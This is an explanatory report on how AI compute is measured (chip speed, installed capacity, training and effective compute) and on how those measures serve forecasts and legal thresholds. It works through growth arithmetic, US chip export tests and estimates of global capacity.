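# Which compute measure should anchor AI capability forecasts and thresholds

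## What is counted when AI compute is counted

"Compute" means the arithmetic that computers carry out to build and run AI models. Most of it happens on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Forecasters of AI progress use compute as an input, and lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written amounts of it into rules for advanced AI. Both groups have to choose among several measures: the speed of a single chip, the computing power installed worldwide, the computing power a dollar buys, the compute used to build one model, and that same compute adjusted for better training methods. These measures grow at very different rates, so a forecast based on one can reach a milestone well before a forecast based on another. The choice of measure can also determine whether a rule covers a particular model.

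### Operations and operations per second

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Counting FLOP requires conventions. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition together, and *Estimation*, the manual for the research group Epoch AI's public database of AI models, counts the pair as two FLOP because chip makers do. Chips can also store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and they work faster with fewer. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for this, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much in its totals as a more precise 32-bit one. US export rules use a measure called Total Processing Performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length.

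FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

FLOP, a count of operations, and FLOP/s, a rate, look so alike that professionals mix them up. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes training compute as the cumulative number of floating point operations "per second" used to train a model, which confuses a total with a rate. The error matters in a legal text because a limit in FLOP applies to a training run however slow the machines, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to a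 fast computer regardless of its use.

### Training and inference

Developers train a model by exposing it to data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process. Inference compute is the number of operations the finished model performs each time somebody uses it.

One model can have three different, correctly calculated amounts of "training compute", depending on which work is counted. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training at Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. In pretraining, a language model learns from a mass of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of the total when the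 EU drafted its AI Act, so leaving out the rest made little difference. Since then, developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning. They also use existing models to write training text for new ones, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the pretraining budget. The AI Act counts the compute used to write such text, Epoch AI's estimates leave it out, and Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining.

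Inference compute complicates the count because a model can often do more when it is allowed to work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. None could finish it on a budget below 30 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Raising the budget did not change the models' training compute.

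### Stock and flow

Installed capacity is the stock of computing power that exists at a given date. Capacity additions are the flow of new computing power sold over a period. Analysts often express both in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that, since 2024, the chips sold in a given quarter have had about 2.5 times the combined computing power of those sold in the same quarter a year earlier. Installed capacity can grow at a different rate from capacity additions. If sales stayed flat, installed capacity would still rise every quarter until old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived.

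Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, so a leading company's compute can grow faster than the world's for some years.

### Three identities

Simple equations connect the rival measures. The first turns hardware into work:

*training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time*

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues present this equation as one of two ways to estimate the compute used to train a model. The equation includes utilisation, the share of peak performance that chips achieve, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs. Its manual applies the equation to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Multiplying that chip time by a peak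 of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The other way is to count the arithmetic operations, regardless of the hardware. For each token of training text, a standard language model uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) list both a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach. Either works well when the developer publishes the inputs, but many developers do not. Epoch AI considers its best estimates accurate to within a factor of three and its most speculative ones, including the one for GPT-4, accurate to within a factor of about 31.

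The second identity turns money into hardware:

*capacity bought = spending × price-performance*

Price-performance is the speed that a dollar buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. The third identity brings in better methods:

*effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency*

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen since a base date. If that factor is three, developers can match a result from that date with a third of the operations. Effective compute expresses the same gain as the number of operations that the old methods would have needed to match the new model.

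The first two identities hold by definition, and the third is an approximation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where a new method using C/f(C) operations matches the old method at C operations. A single multiplier hides the fact that f can vary with scale, since some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. The multiplier also depends on which performance test the analyst picks. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that published estimates of the yearly gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

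A hypothetical example shows how price-performance, training compute and effective compute are related. A company spends $25 million on chips that cost $25,000 each and have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Price-performance is 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, and the company gets 1,000 chips with a combined peak of 10^18 FLOP/s. It trains a model on them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of peak. Training compute is 10^18 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If training methods are nine times as efficient as at the base date, effective compute is about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

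### Growth factors and doubling times

Some sources report growth as a factor per year and others as a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year has grown by g^T after T years. Setting g^T equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

*doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g*

With g = 2.5, chip sales double every 0.76 years, or nine months. Heim and Koessler report that training compute grows fourfold each year, which means it doubles every six months.

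When quantities multiply, so do their growth factors. Suppose that a year later the company in the example has twice the money, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much speed, and training methods have again become three times as efficient. The company trains its next model only on the new chips, at the same utilisation and for the same 100 days.

| Measure | First year | Second year | Growth factor | Doubling time |
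|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar) | 4 × 10^10 | 5.6 × 10^10 | 1.4 | 25 months |
| Spending | $25 million | $50 million | 2 | 12 months |
| Capacity bought (FLOP/s) | 10^18 | 2.8 × 10^18 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Effective compute (FLOP at base-date methods) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 8.4 | 4 months |

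Every row describes the same company in the same year, but the doubling times range from four months to more than two years. If the company keeps its old chips, its installed capacity grows by yet another factor, 3.8, from 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, although its purchases grew only 2.8-fold.

Although the multiplication is exact for every single model, it can fail when applied to published trends. Epoch AI split the growth of training compute for leading models since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training runs (1.53-fold). These multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, but training compute grew 4.17-fold. Utilisation explains little of the gap, since it rose only slightly in the few models with data. Most of the gap comes from missing records, because of which each trend is based on a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models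 with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct estimate. Multiplying growth rates from separate sources introduces the same kind of error.

### What a good anchor has to do

Analysts settled on compute because model performance improves predictably with it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured the loss, or error in predicting the next token, of many models of different sizes. Loss fell smoothly as a power law of training compute, with some of the paper's trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. When compute was well allocated, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. Later work also ties compute to practical ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that, within two families of models that differ in size but share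 their training methods, the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. Another advantage of compute is that developers know it before the model exists, because large training runs cost millions of dollars and companies plan the number of operations in advance.

Forecasters need an input that tracks capability, and training compute is a much better guide to next year's best model than to a model picked at random. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 language models released up to March 2025. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, but for only 32 percent of the variation across all the models. Forecasters also need a trend stable enough to extend. Chip sales surged in 2023 and have grown more slowly since,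 so a forecast that extended that year's growth would have been too high.

A legal threshold needs a measure that is hard to game and that developers and regulators can determine in advance, or duties that apply during training come too late. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is hard to game because a developer who cuts it generally gets a weaker model, whereas a company can deliberately build a model that does badly on a particular test. Their argument assumes that training methods stay the same and that all the compute is counted. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, and a regulator who counts only the small model's training run misses most of the compute behind it. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute.

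The number should also keep its meaning over time, which is raw compute's greatest weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that, with algorithmic efficiency improving threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. A fixed limit therefore allows stronger models every year. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. That was the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had required companies to report. Effective compute would correct for efficiency gains, but nobody can measure it until the model is finished and tested.

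## Operations per second of a single chip

Chip makers publish a peak speed for every AI chip they sell. They calculate it by multiplying the number of arithmetic circuits by the operations each one performs per clock cycle and by the number of cycles per second. Nvidia's H100 does most of its AI work in 528 tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. With 16-bit numbers, each tensor core performs 1,024 operations per cycle, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second:

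*528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10^9 = 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s*

The H100's peak is therefore 989 trillion operations per second, but only for 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also lists 67 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit. Anyone basing a forecast or a law on chip speed has to choose among these figures first.

### Why one chip has several peak speeds

A 32-bit floating-point number uses one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the digits. The 16-bit format FP16 uses ten bits for the digits, enough for about three decimal digits. Neural networks usually work well at this lower precision, which allows smaller multiplying circuits and halves both the memory each number takes and the time needed to move it. Epoch AI describes how developers have gradually moved to shorter formats, on chips optimised for them.

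The speed of Nvidia's B200, announced in March 2024, depends heavily on the number format. Epoch AI's chip table lists it at 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, 2,200 trillion at 16 bits and 1,100 trillion in TF32, a format that stores numbers in 32 bits but uses only 19 of them in multiplication. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which bypasses the tensor cores, reaches 62 trillion. Each step to a shorter format roughly doubles the speed, but the largest increase, about 18-fold, comes from using the tensor cores.

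Advertised peaks can also assume sparse arithmetic. Since the A100, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip half the multiplications if the developer sets two of every four parameters to zero. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as done, which doubles the H100's 16-bit figure from 989 to 1,979 trillion operations per second. A model without that pattern of zeros gets only the lower, dense speed. Analysts can easily use the doubled figure by mistake. Epoch AI writes that the H100 is 59 times faster with 8-bit integers than with 32-bit numbers, but the speeds in its own table give a ratio of 30. Nvidia's sparse 8-bit figure would account for the difference.

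Slow memory is one reason training runs fall well short of even the dense peak. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports that the peak speed of 47 AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and memory bandwidth (the amount of data a chip can read from memory per second) doubled only every four years. Peak speed can therefore grow faster than the speed developers actually get, unless they find ways to do more arithmetic with each number they fetch from memory.

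### How much of the growth comes from shorter formats

The table gives the dense peak speeds of five Nvidia chips in trillions of operations per second. The figures agree with Epoch AI's rounded chip data.

| Chip | Release | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 11 | 21 | – |
| V100 | June 2017 | 16 | 125 | – |
| A100 | May 2020 | 19 | 312 | 624 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 |
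| B200 | March 2024 | 62 | 2,200 | 4,500 |

At 32 bits, speed rose 5.6-fold from the P100 to the B200, or about 24 percent a year, equivalent to doubling every 3.2 years, although it fell slightly between the last two chips. At each chip's fastest listed format (16 bits for the P100 and 8 bits for the B200), speed rose 214-fold, or 96 percent a year, equivalent to doubling roughly every year.

The 214-fold gain is the product of three factors. General improvement, which also shows up at 32 bits, contributed a factor of 5.6. Tensor cores for 16-bit arithmetic contributed a factor of about 19, and the step from 16 to 8 bits contributed a factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale, tensor cores and shorter formats together account for about two thirds of the growth. Epoch AI, which looked at many more chips, attributes about half of the improvement since their introduction to them.

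Trends fitted to many chips are also slower than the one between these two flagships. Epoch AI puts growth at 36 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic, finds a similar trend at 32 bits, and treats gains from tensor cores and optimised formats as additional. When it launched its hardware database, Epoch AI gave a figure of about 20 percent a year for raw operations per second. A forecaster can therefore find credible figures for annual growth in chip speed ranging from about 20 to nearly 100 percent.

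The fast end of that range is a poor guide to the future. An 8-bit format can be halved only three more times before each number is a single bit. Developers also take years to adopt a new format for training. According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), each of the two 16-bit formats was used in half of new models by about its third year. If 8-bit training follows the same path, it will become standard around 2028. Training at 4 bits is still hard to keep stable. The 16-bit column is therefore the safer choice for forecasting training compute, even though newer chips advertise much higher speeds.

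### Total Processing Performance and what it leaves out

Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, largely avoids the choice of format:

*TPP = dense peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length*

For the H100, TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits, practically the same. A chip maker who doubles the speed by halving the number of bits therefore gains nothing in TPP. Speedups from tensor cores still count in full, so TPP rose about 107-fold from the P100 to the B200, half as much as raw speed.

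Nvidia made the H20 chip for China. Its dense 16-bit peak is 148 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, or 15 percent of the H100's. But the H20 reads from memory faster than the H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s) compared with 3,350, and TPP does not measure memory speed.

How much a chip's peak operations per second matter depends on the work. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read every parameter of the model from memory and perform about two operations with each. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 16 bits each. The H100 can read that 56 times per second, so it can write at most 56 tokens per second, using about a third of one percent of its peak operations per second. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but can write 67 tokens per second, a fifth more, because it reads memory faster.

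The H100 is faster when many users share a chip, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. Ignoring other memory traffic, arithmetic becomes the limit on speed at about 37 simultaneous users for the H20 and about 295 for the H100. With more users than that, the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast, the ratio of their TPPs. Training also involves a lot of arithmetic per byte, so TPP is a better guide to training than to inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

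Buyers seem to have valued chip features that TPP doesn't measure. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 customers paid nearly three times as much per unit of TPP for the H20 as for the H100 and H200. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies could not legally import the better chips, so they may have paid extra for the H20.

### Three export tests

The United States has changed its technical test for AI chips twice since 2022, and each version relied on a different set of specifications.

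The October 2022 rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised a year later, required a licence for a chip if its speed times its bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, included the second condition because large models train on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The A100 met both conditions, with 312 × 16 = 4,992 and exactly 600 GB/s.

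The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so failing one was enough to avoid it. Nvidia cut the A100's link to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did the same to the H100, whose link runs at 900 GB/s, to make the H800. Both chips kept the 16-bit peak speed of the originals. A slower link makes large training runs less efficient but still possible. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

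In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from the test and kept the threshold for processing speed. The bureau's reason, quoted by Export Compliance Daily, was that some chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the rule also replaced the old product of bit length and processing speed with total processing performance (TPP), which is more clearly defined.

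The bureau added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. It closes an obvious loophole. Four small chips with a TPP of 4,000 each would all pass a limit of 4,800, but together they would slightly exceed an H100. If each had 400 square millimetres of silicon, its density would be 10, far above the limit. The 2023 test covers a chip if it meets any one of these conditions:

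- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 5.92
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The first two conditions define the upper tier of controlled chips, and the last two define a lower tier. The 5.92 limit is just below the A100's density of about 6.0.

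Nvidia designed the H20 to pass this test. Manufacturers cannot print a single piece of silicon much larger than 850 square millimetres, so a one-piece chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of at least 2.8 and meets the third condition. In practice, a one-piece chip must therefore stay below 2,400, and the H20's TPP is 2,368. The H20 has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, which gives it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 in the last condition.

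Nvidia only had to slow down a link for the A800 to pass the 2022 test, but it had to give up 85 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed for the H20 to pass the 2023 test. The limit on TPP was thus much harder to get around than the limit on link speed, though it still let Nvidia give the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100.

The US government closed that gap in April 2025 without changing the TPP limits. It told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China now needed a licence. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that the government later began to issue licences, but that Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter whose results it announced that August.

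The United States then loosened its export controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, as JD Supra recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. Applications to export to China had faced a presumption of denial, but the bureau now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters still need a licence, and the presumption of denial remains for chips at or above either limit.

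Memory bandwidth thus became a numerical limit beside TPP. The rule counts all traffic between the processor and its memory chips, whether or not they share a package, so a manufacturer cannot get under the limit by moving memory elsewhere on the board. Both limits seem to come from existing products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the MI325X at a TPP of 20,800 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, just inside both limits.

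The next table applies each test to seven Nvidia chips, including some that Nvidia released later. Bandwidths are in GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Memory bandwidth | October 2022 test | October 2023 test | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | controlled | controlled | below |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | free | controlled | below |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 | controlled | controlled | below |
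| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | free | controlled | below |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | free | free | below |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 | controlled | controlled | below |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | controlled | controlled | above |

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP and are equivalent under the 2023 test. But the H200 reads from memory 43 percent faster, so it can generate text for a single user more quickly.

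### What a limit per chip can control

A regulator can check a chip's specifications before anybody uses it, which is an advantage over measures that depend on the finished model. The January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity before export, and the laboratory can test a sample from each batch. Manufacturers publish most of these figures, so a company knows early in the design whether its chip will exceed a limit. Nvidia could therefore aim for a TPP 32 points below the 2,400 limit.

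But a limit on each chip does not limit a buyer's total. Seven H20s have a higher combined TPP than one H100, and the 2023 test did not limit how many H20s a company could buy. The January 2026 rule therefore adds a cap on quantity. An exporter may not send China and Macau more than half the combined TPP it has shipped to US customers in the same product. Since every unit of a product has the same TPP, the exporter can send at most one chip there for every two it has shipped to US customers.

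Events in 2026 showed that the technical limits are a poor guide to how many chips reach China. In July, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had arrived. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent each had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

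By November, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its third quarter at $2.4 billion. At Epoch AI's 2025 figure of $26,000 per H100 or H200, that would be about 92,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number approved. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped these shipments and left Chinese data centre revenue out of its next forecast.

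Regulators also can't tell from a chip's speed who uses it. A Chinese company can rent a B200 in another country without importing anything. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there pass chips on, with an exception for companies based in the United States. These provisions depend on the customer and the location, so TPP only determines which chips they cover.

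The quantities that chip speed leaves out matter even more for forecasters. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest came from using more chips, which depends on what they cost and how many the industry can make.

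## Total installed computing capacity

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so analysts have to estimate installed capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. The figure is a long sum:

*installed capacity = sum over all chip models of (units sold × H100-equivalents per unit)*

The number of units is uncertain because suppliers rarely publish it. The number of H100-equivalents per unit depends on the task the analyst has in mind, and the choice of task can change the total far more than an error in the unit count.

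### Counting chips from company accounts

Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' notes and press coverage of five suppliers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Dividing a supplier's revenue from a chip by the chip's average price gives a rough number of units. For example, revenue of $19.8 billion at $25,000 per chip implies about 791,000 chips, the number of H100s and H200s that Epoch AI lists for the third quarter of 2024.

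The table shows the whole sum for that quarter. The range spans the 5th to 95th percentiles of Epoch AI's unit estimate.

| Chip | Units | Range | H100-equivalents per unit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 791,000 | 676,000–930,000 | 1 | 791,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 274,000 | 212,000–354,000 | 0.15 | 41,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 358,000 | 216,000–535,000 | 0.20 | 71,000 |
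| Google TPU v5p | 160,000 | 100,000–231,000 | 0.46 | 74,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 40,000 | 16,000–72,000 | 0.93 | 37,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 94,000 | 75,000–119,000 | 1.32 | 125,000 |
| AMD MI300A | 44,000 | 33,000–56,000 | 0.99 | 43,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 4,000 | 2,000–8,000 | 0.19 | 1,000 |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | 250,000 | – | 0.19 | 48,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 125,000 | – | 0.67 | 84,000 |
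| Huawei Ascend 910B | 100,000 | 88,000–125,000 | 0.35 | 35,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 6,000–25,000 | 0.77 | 10,000 |
| Total | 2.25 million | | 0.60 | 1.36 million |

The H100 and H200 made up 35 percent of the chips but 58 percent of the capacity. The estimate for these two chips is among the most reliable, with an error of less than 20 percent in either direction, compared with 40 to 50 percent for Google's TPU v5e. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and warns readers not to take its Huawei ranges "too literally". It gives no range for Amazon and calls the Trainium1 figure speculative.

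Coverage also changes over time, which can distort growth rates. In Epoch AI's table, the rows for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in 2024. Those three companies account for a quarter of the capacity listed for the first quarter of that year, so total additions appear to jump by 73 percent in three months. Additions for Nvidia and Google alone rose by 30 percent. The table omits makers of more unusual chips, such as Groq and Cerebras.

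Counting chips would miss much of the growth. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the quarter before. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because Broadcom shipped more powerful models. That is 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, compared with an average of 0.33 for the TPUs in the table.

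### Checks from electricity and known data centres

Analysts can check estimates of installed capacity without relying on company accounts by estimating how much power AI data centres draw and dividing it by the watts needed per H100-equivalent. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so 15 million of them would draw 10.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI puts the power draw of the chips it tracks at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, but it calculated this from the same chip counts, so the agreement does not independently confirm them.

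Estimating computing capacity from power use requires knowing the mix of chips. By Epoch AI's figures, an H20 uses about 2,700 watts per H100-equivalent and a TPU v6e about 410. One gigawatt could therefore run H20s equivalent to 370,000 H100s, or TPU v6es equivalent to 2.4 million. The analyst also has to subtract the power used for cooling, networking and the rest of the server, and few chips run at their rated power all the time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide draw of AI computing at "tens of gigawatts" in July 2026, which is too vague to correct a capacity estimate based on chip sales. Power data is more useful for a single site whose chips are known.

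Analysts can also add up the capacity of individual data centres. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI's list covered more than 60 sites in July 2026, with about 12 million H100-equivalents between them, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. The 12 million and the 27 percent can't both describe the same chips. Together they imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, but even if the 15 million from around the end of 2025 had doubled in seven months, the total would have been only 30 million. The 12 million most likely includes sites still under construction.

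An older list of GPU clusters covers even less. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI* puts the list's coverage at 10 to 20 percent of world performance, but wrongly applies that share to Epoch AI's growth estimate, which is based on chip sales. Lists of sites are still useful because they show where large training runs could happen. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

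### Seven months or nine

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. Early in 2026 it wrote that "total available computing capacity" had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October it wrote that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

It is tempting to explain the gap as the difference between a stock and a flow. But Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, writes that the 3.3-fold trend was a fit to the quarterly quantities of compute sold. Both numbers therefore describe the flow, and they differ mainly because they cover different years. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages out at about 3.3-fold:

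*(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3*

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports a 90 percent interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold for the longer trend, which excludes the more recent rate. The interval allows only for noise around a steady trend, but the growth rate changed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that growth may have slowed further since 2024, but that the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

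Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia show that the stock of computing capacity behaves differently from the flow of additions. The table below adds up the Nvidia chips sold since the start of 2022, counting a B200 as 2.27 H100s. The last two rows are hypothetical and assume additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | Fourth-quarter additions (H100-equivalents) | Growth | Total sold by year end | Growth |
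|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 77,000 | – | 269,000 | – |
| 2023 | 450,000 | 5.8-fold | 1.36 million | 5.1-fold |
| 2024 | 1.19 million | 2.6-fold | 4.64 million | 3.4-fold |
| 2025 (hypothetical) | 2.97 million | 2.5-fold | 12.8 million | 2.8-fold |
| 2026 (hypothetical) | 7.42 million | 2.5-fold | 33.3 million | 2.6-fold |

A slowdown in sales shows up in additions before it shows up in the total. In 2024, growth in additions fell by more than half, but the total still grew 3.4-fold, because Nvidia had sold so little before the 2023 surge that a year of sales at the new level far exceeded everything already installed. The growth of the total then falls towards that of additions over several years. Extending the 3.4-fold growth of 2024 for two more years would give a forecast of 54 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, over 60 percent more than the 33 million in the table.

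Cumulative sales also include chips that no longer run, but so far this makes little difference. The A100s and A800s that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023 amount to about 320,000 H100-equivalents, so scrapping all of them would cut the 15 million total by about 2 percent. Retirement will matter much more if sales level off, because old chips will then make up a larger share of the total.

Chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on are a bigger problem. If installation takes three months and capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, running capacity is about 20 percent below the total sold. A constant delay doesn't change the growth rate, but a shortage of power or buildings would lengthen the delay, making sales a misleading guide to both the amount of running capacity and its growth rate. Accounting dates add a smaller lag. Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin chips by the time of Epoch AI's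 October analysis, but had recorded no Rubin sales in the fiscal quarter that ended in July.

### What counts as one H100

Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100. The ratio is the same at 16 bits because both chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Google's TPU v4 performs 275 trillion operations per second in either format, which makes it 0.14 of an H100 at 8 bits and 0.28 at 16 bits. The standard 8-bit conversion therefore undercounts the TPU v4 by half in an estimate of how much 16-bit training the world could do in 2022.

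Counting chips by memory bandwidth changes the totals more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024. Those chips are equivalent to 144,000 H100s by 8-bit speed and 1.15 million by memory bandwidth, eight times as many. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so the choice of measure has a large effect on any estimate of Chinese capacity. Epoch AI calculates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Calculating those shares by memory bandwidth would give the H20s far more weight.

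Memory bandwidth can't simply replace speed as the standard. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites an Epoch AI chart in which the total memory bandwidth shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year. The chart counts only high-bandwidth memory, the separate memory chips packaged beside most AI processors. Groq's processor would count as zero because it keeps its data on the processor itself, even though it can read that data at 150,000 GB/s.

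### The Inference Performance Index

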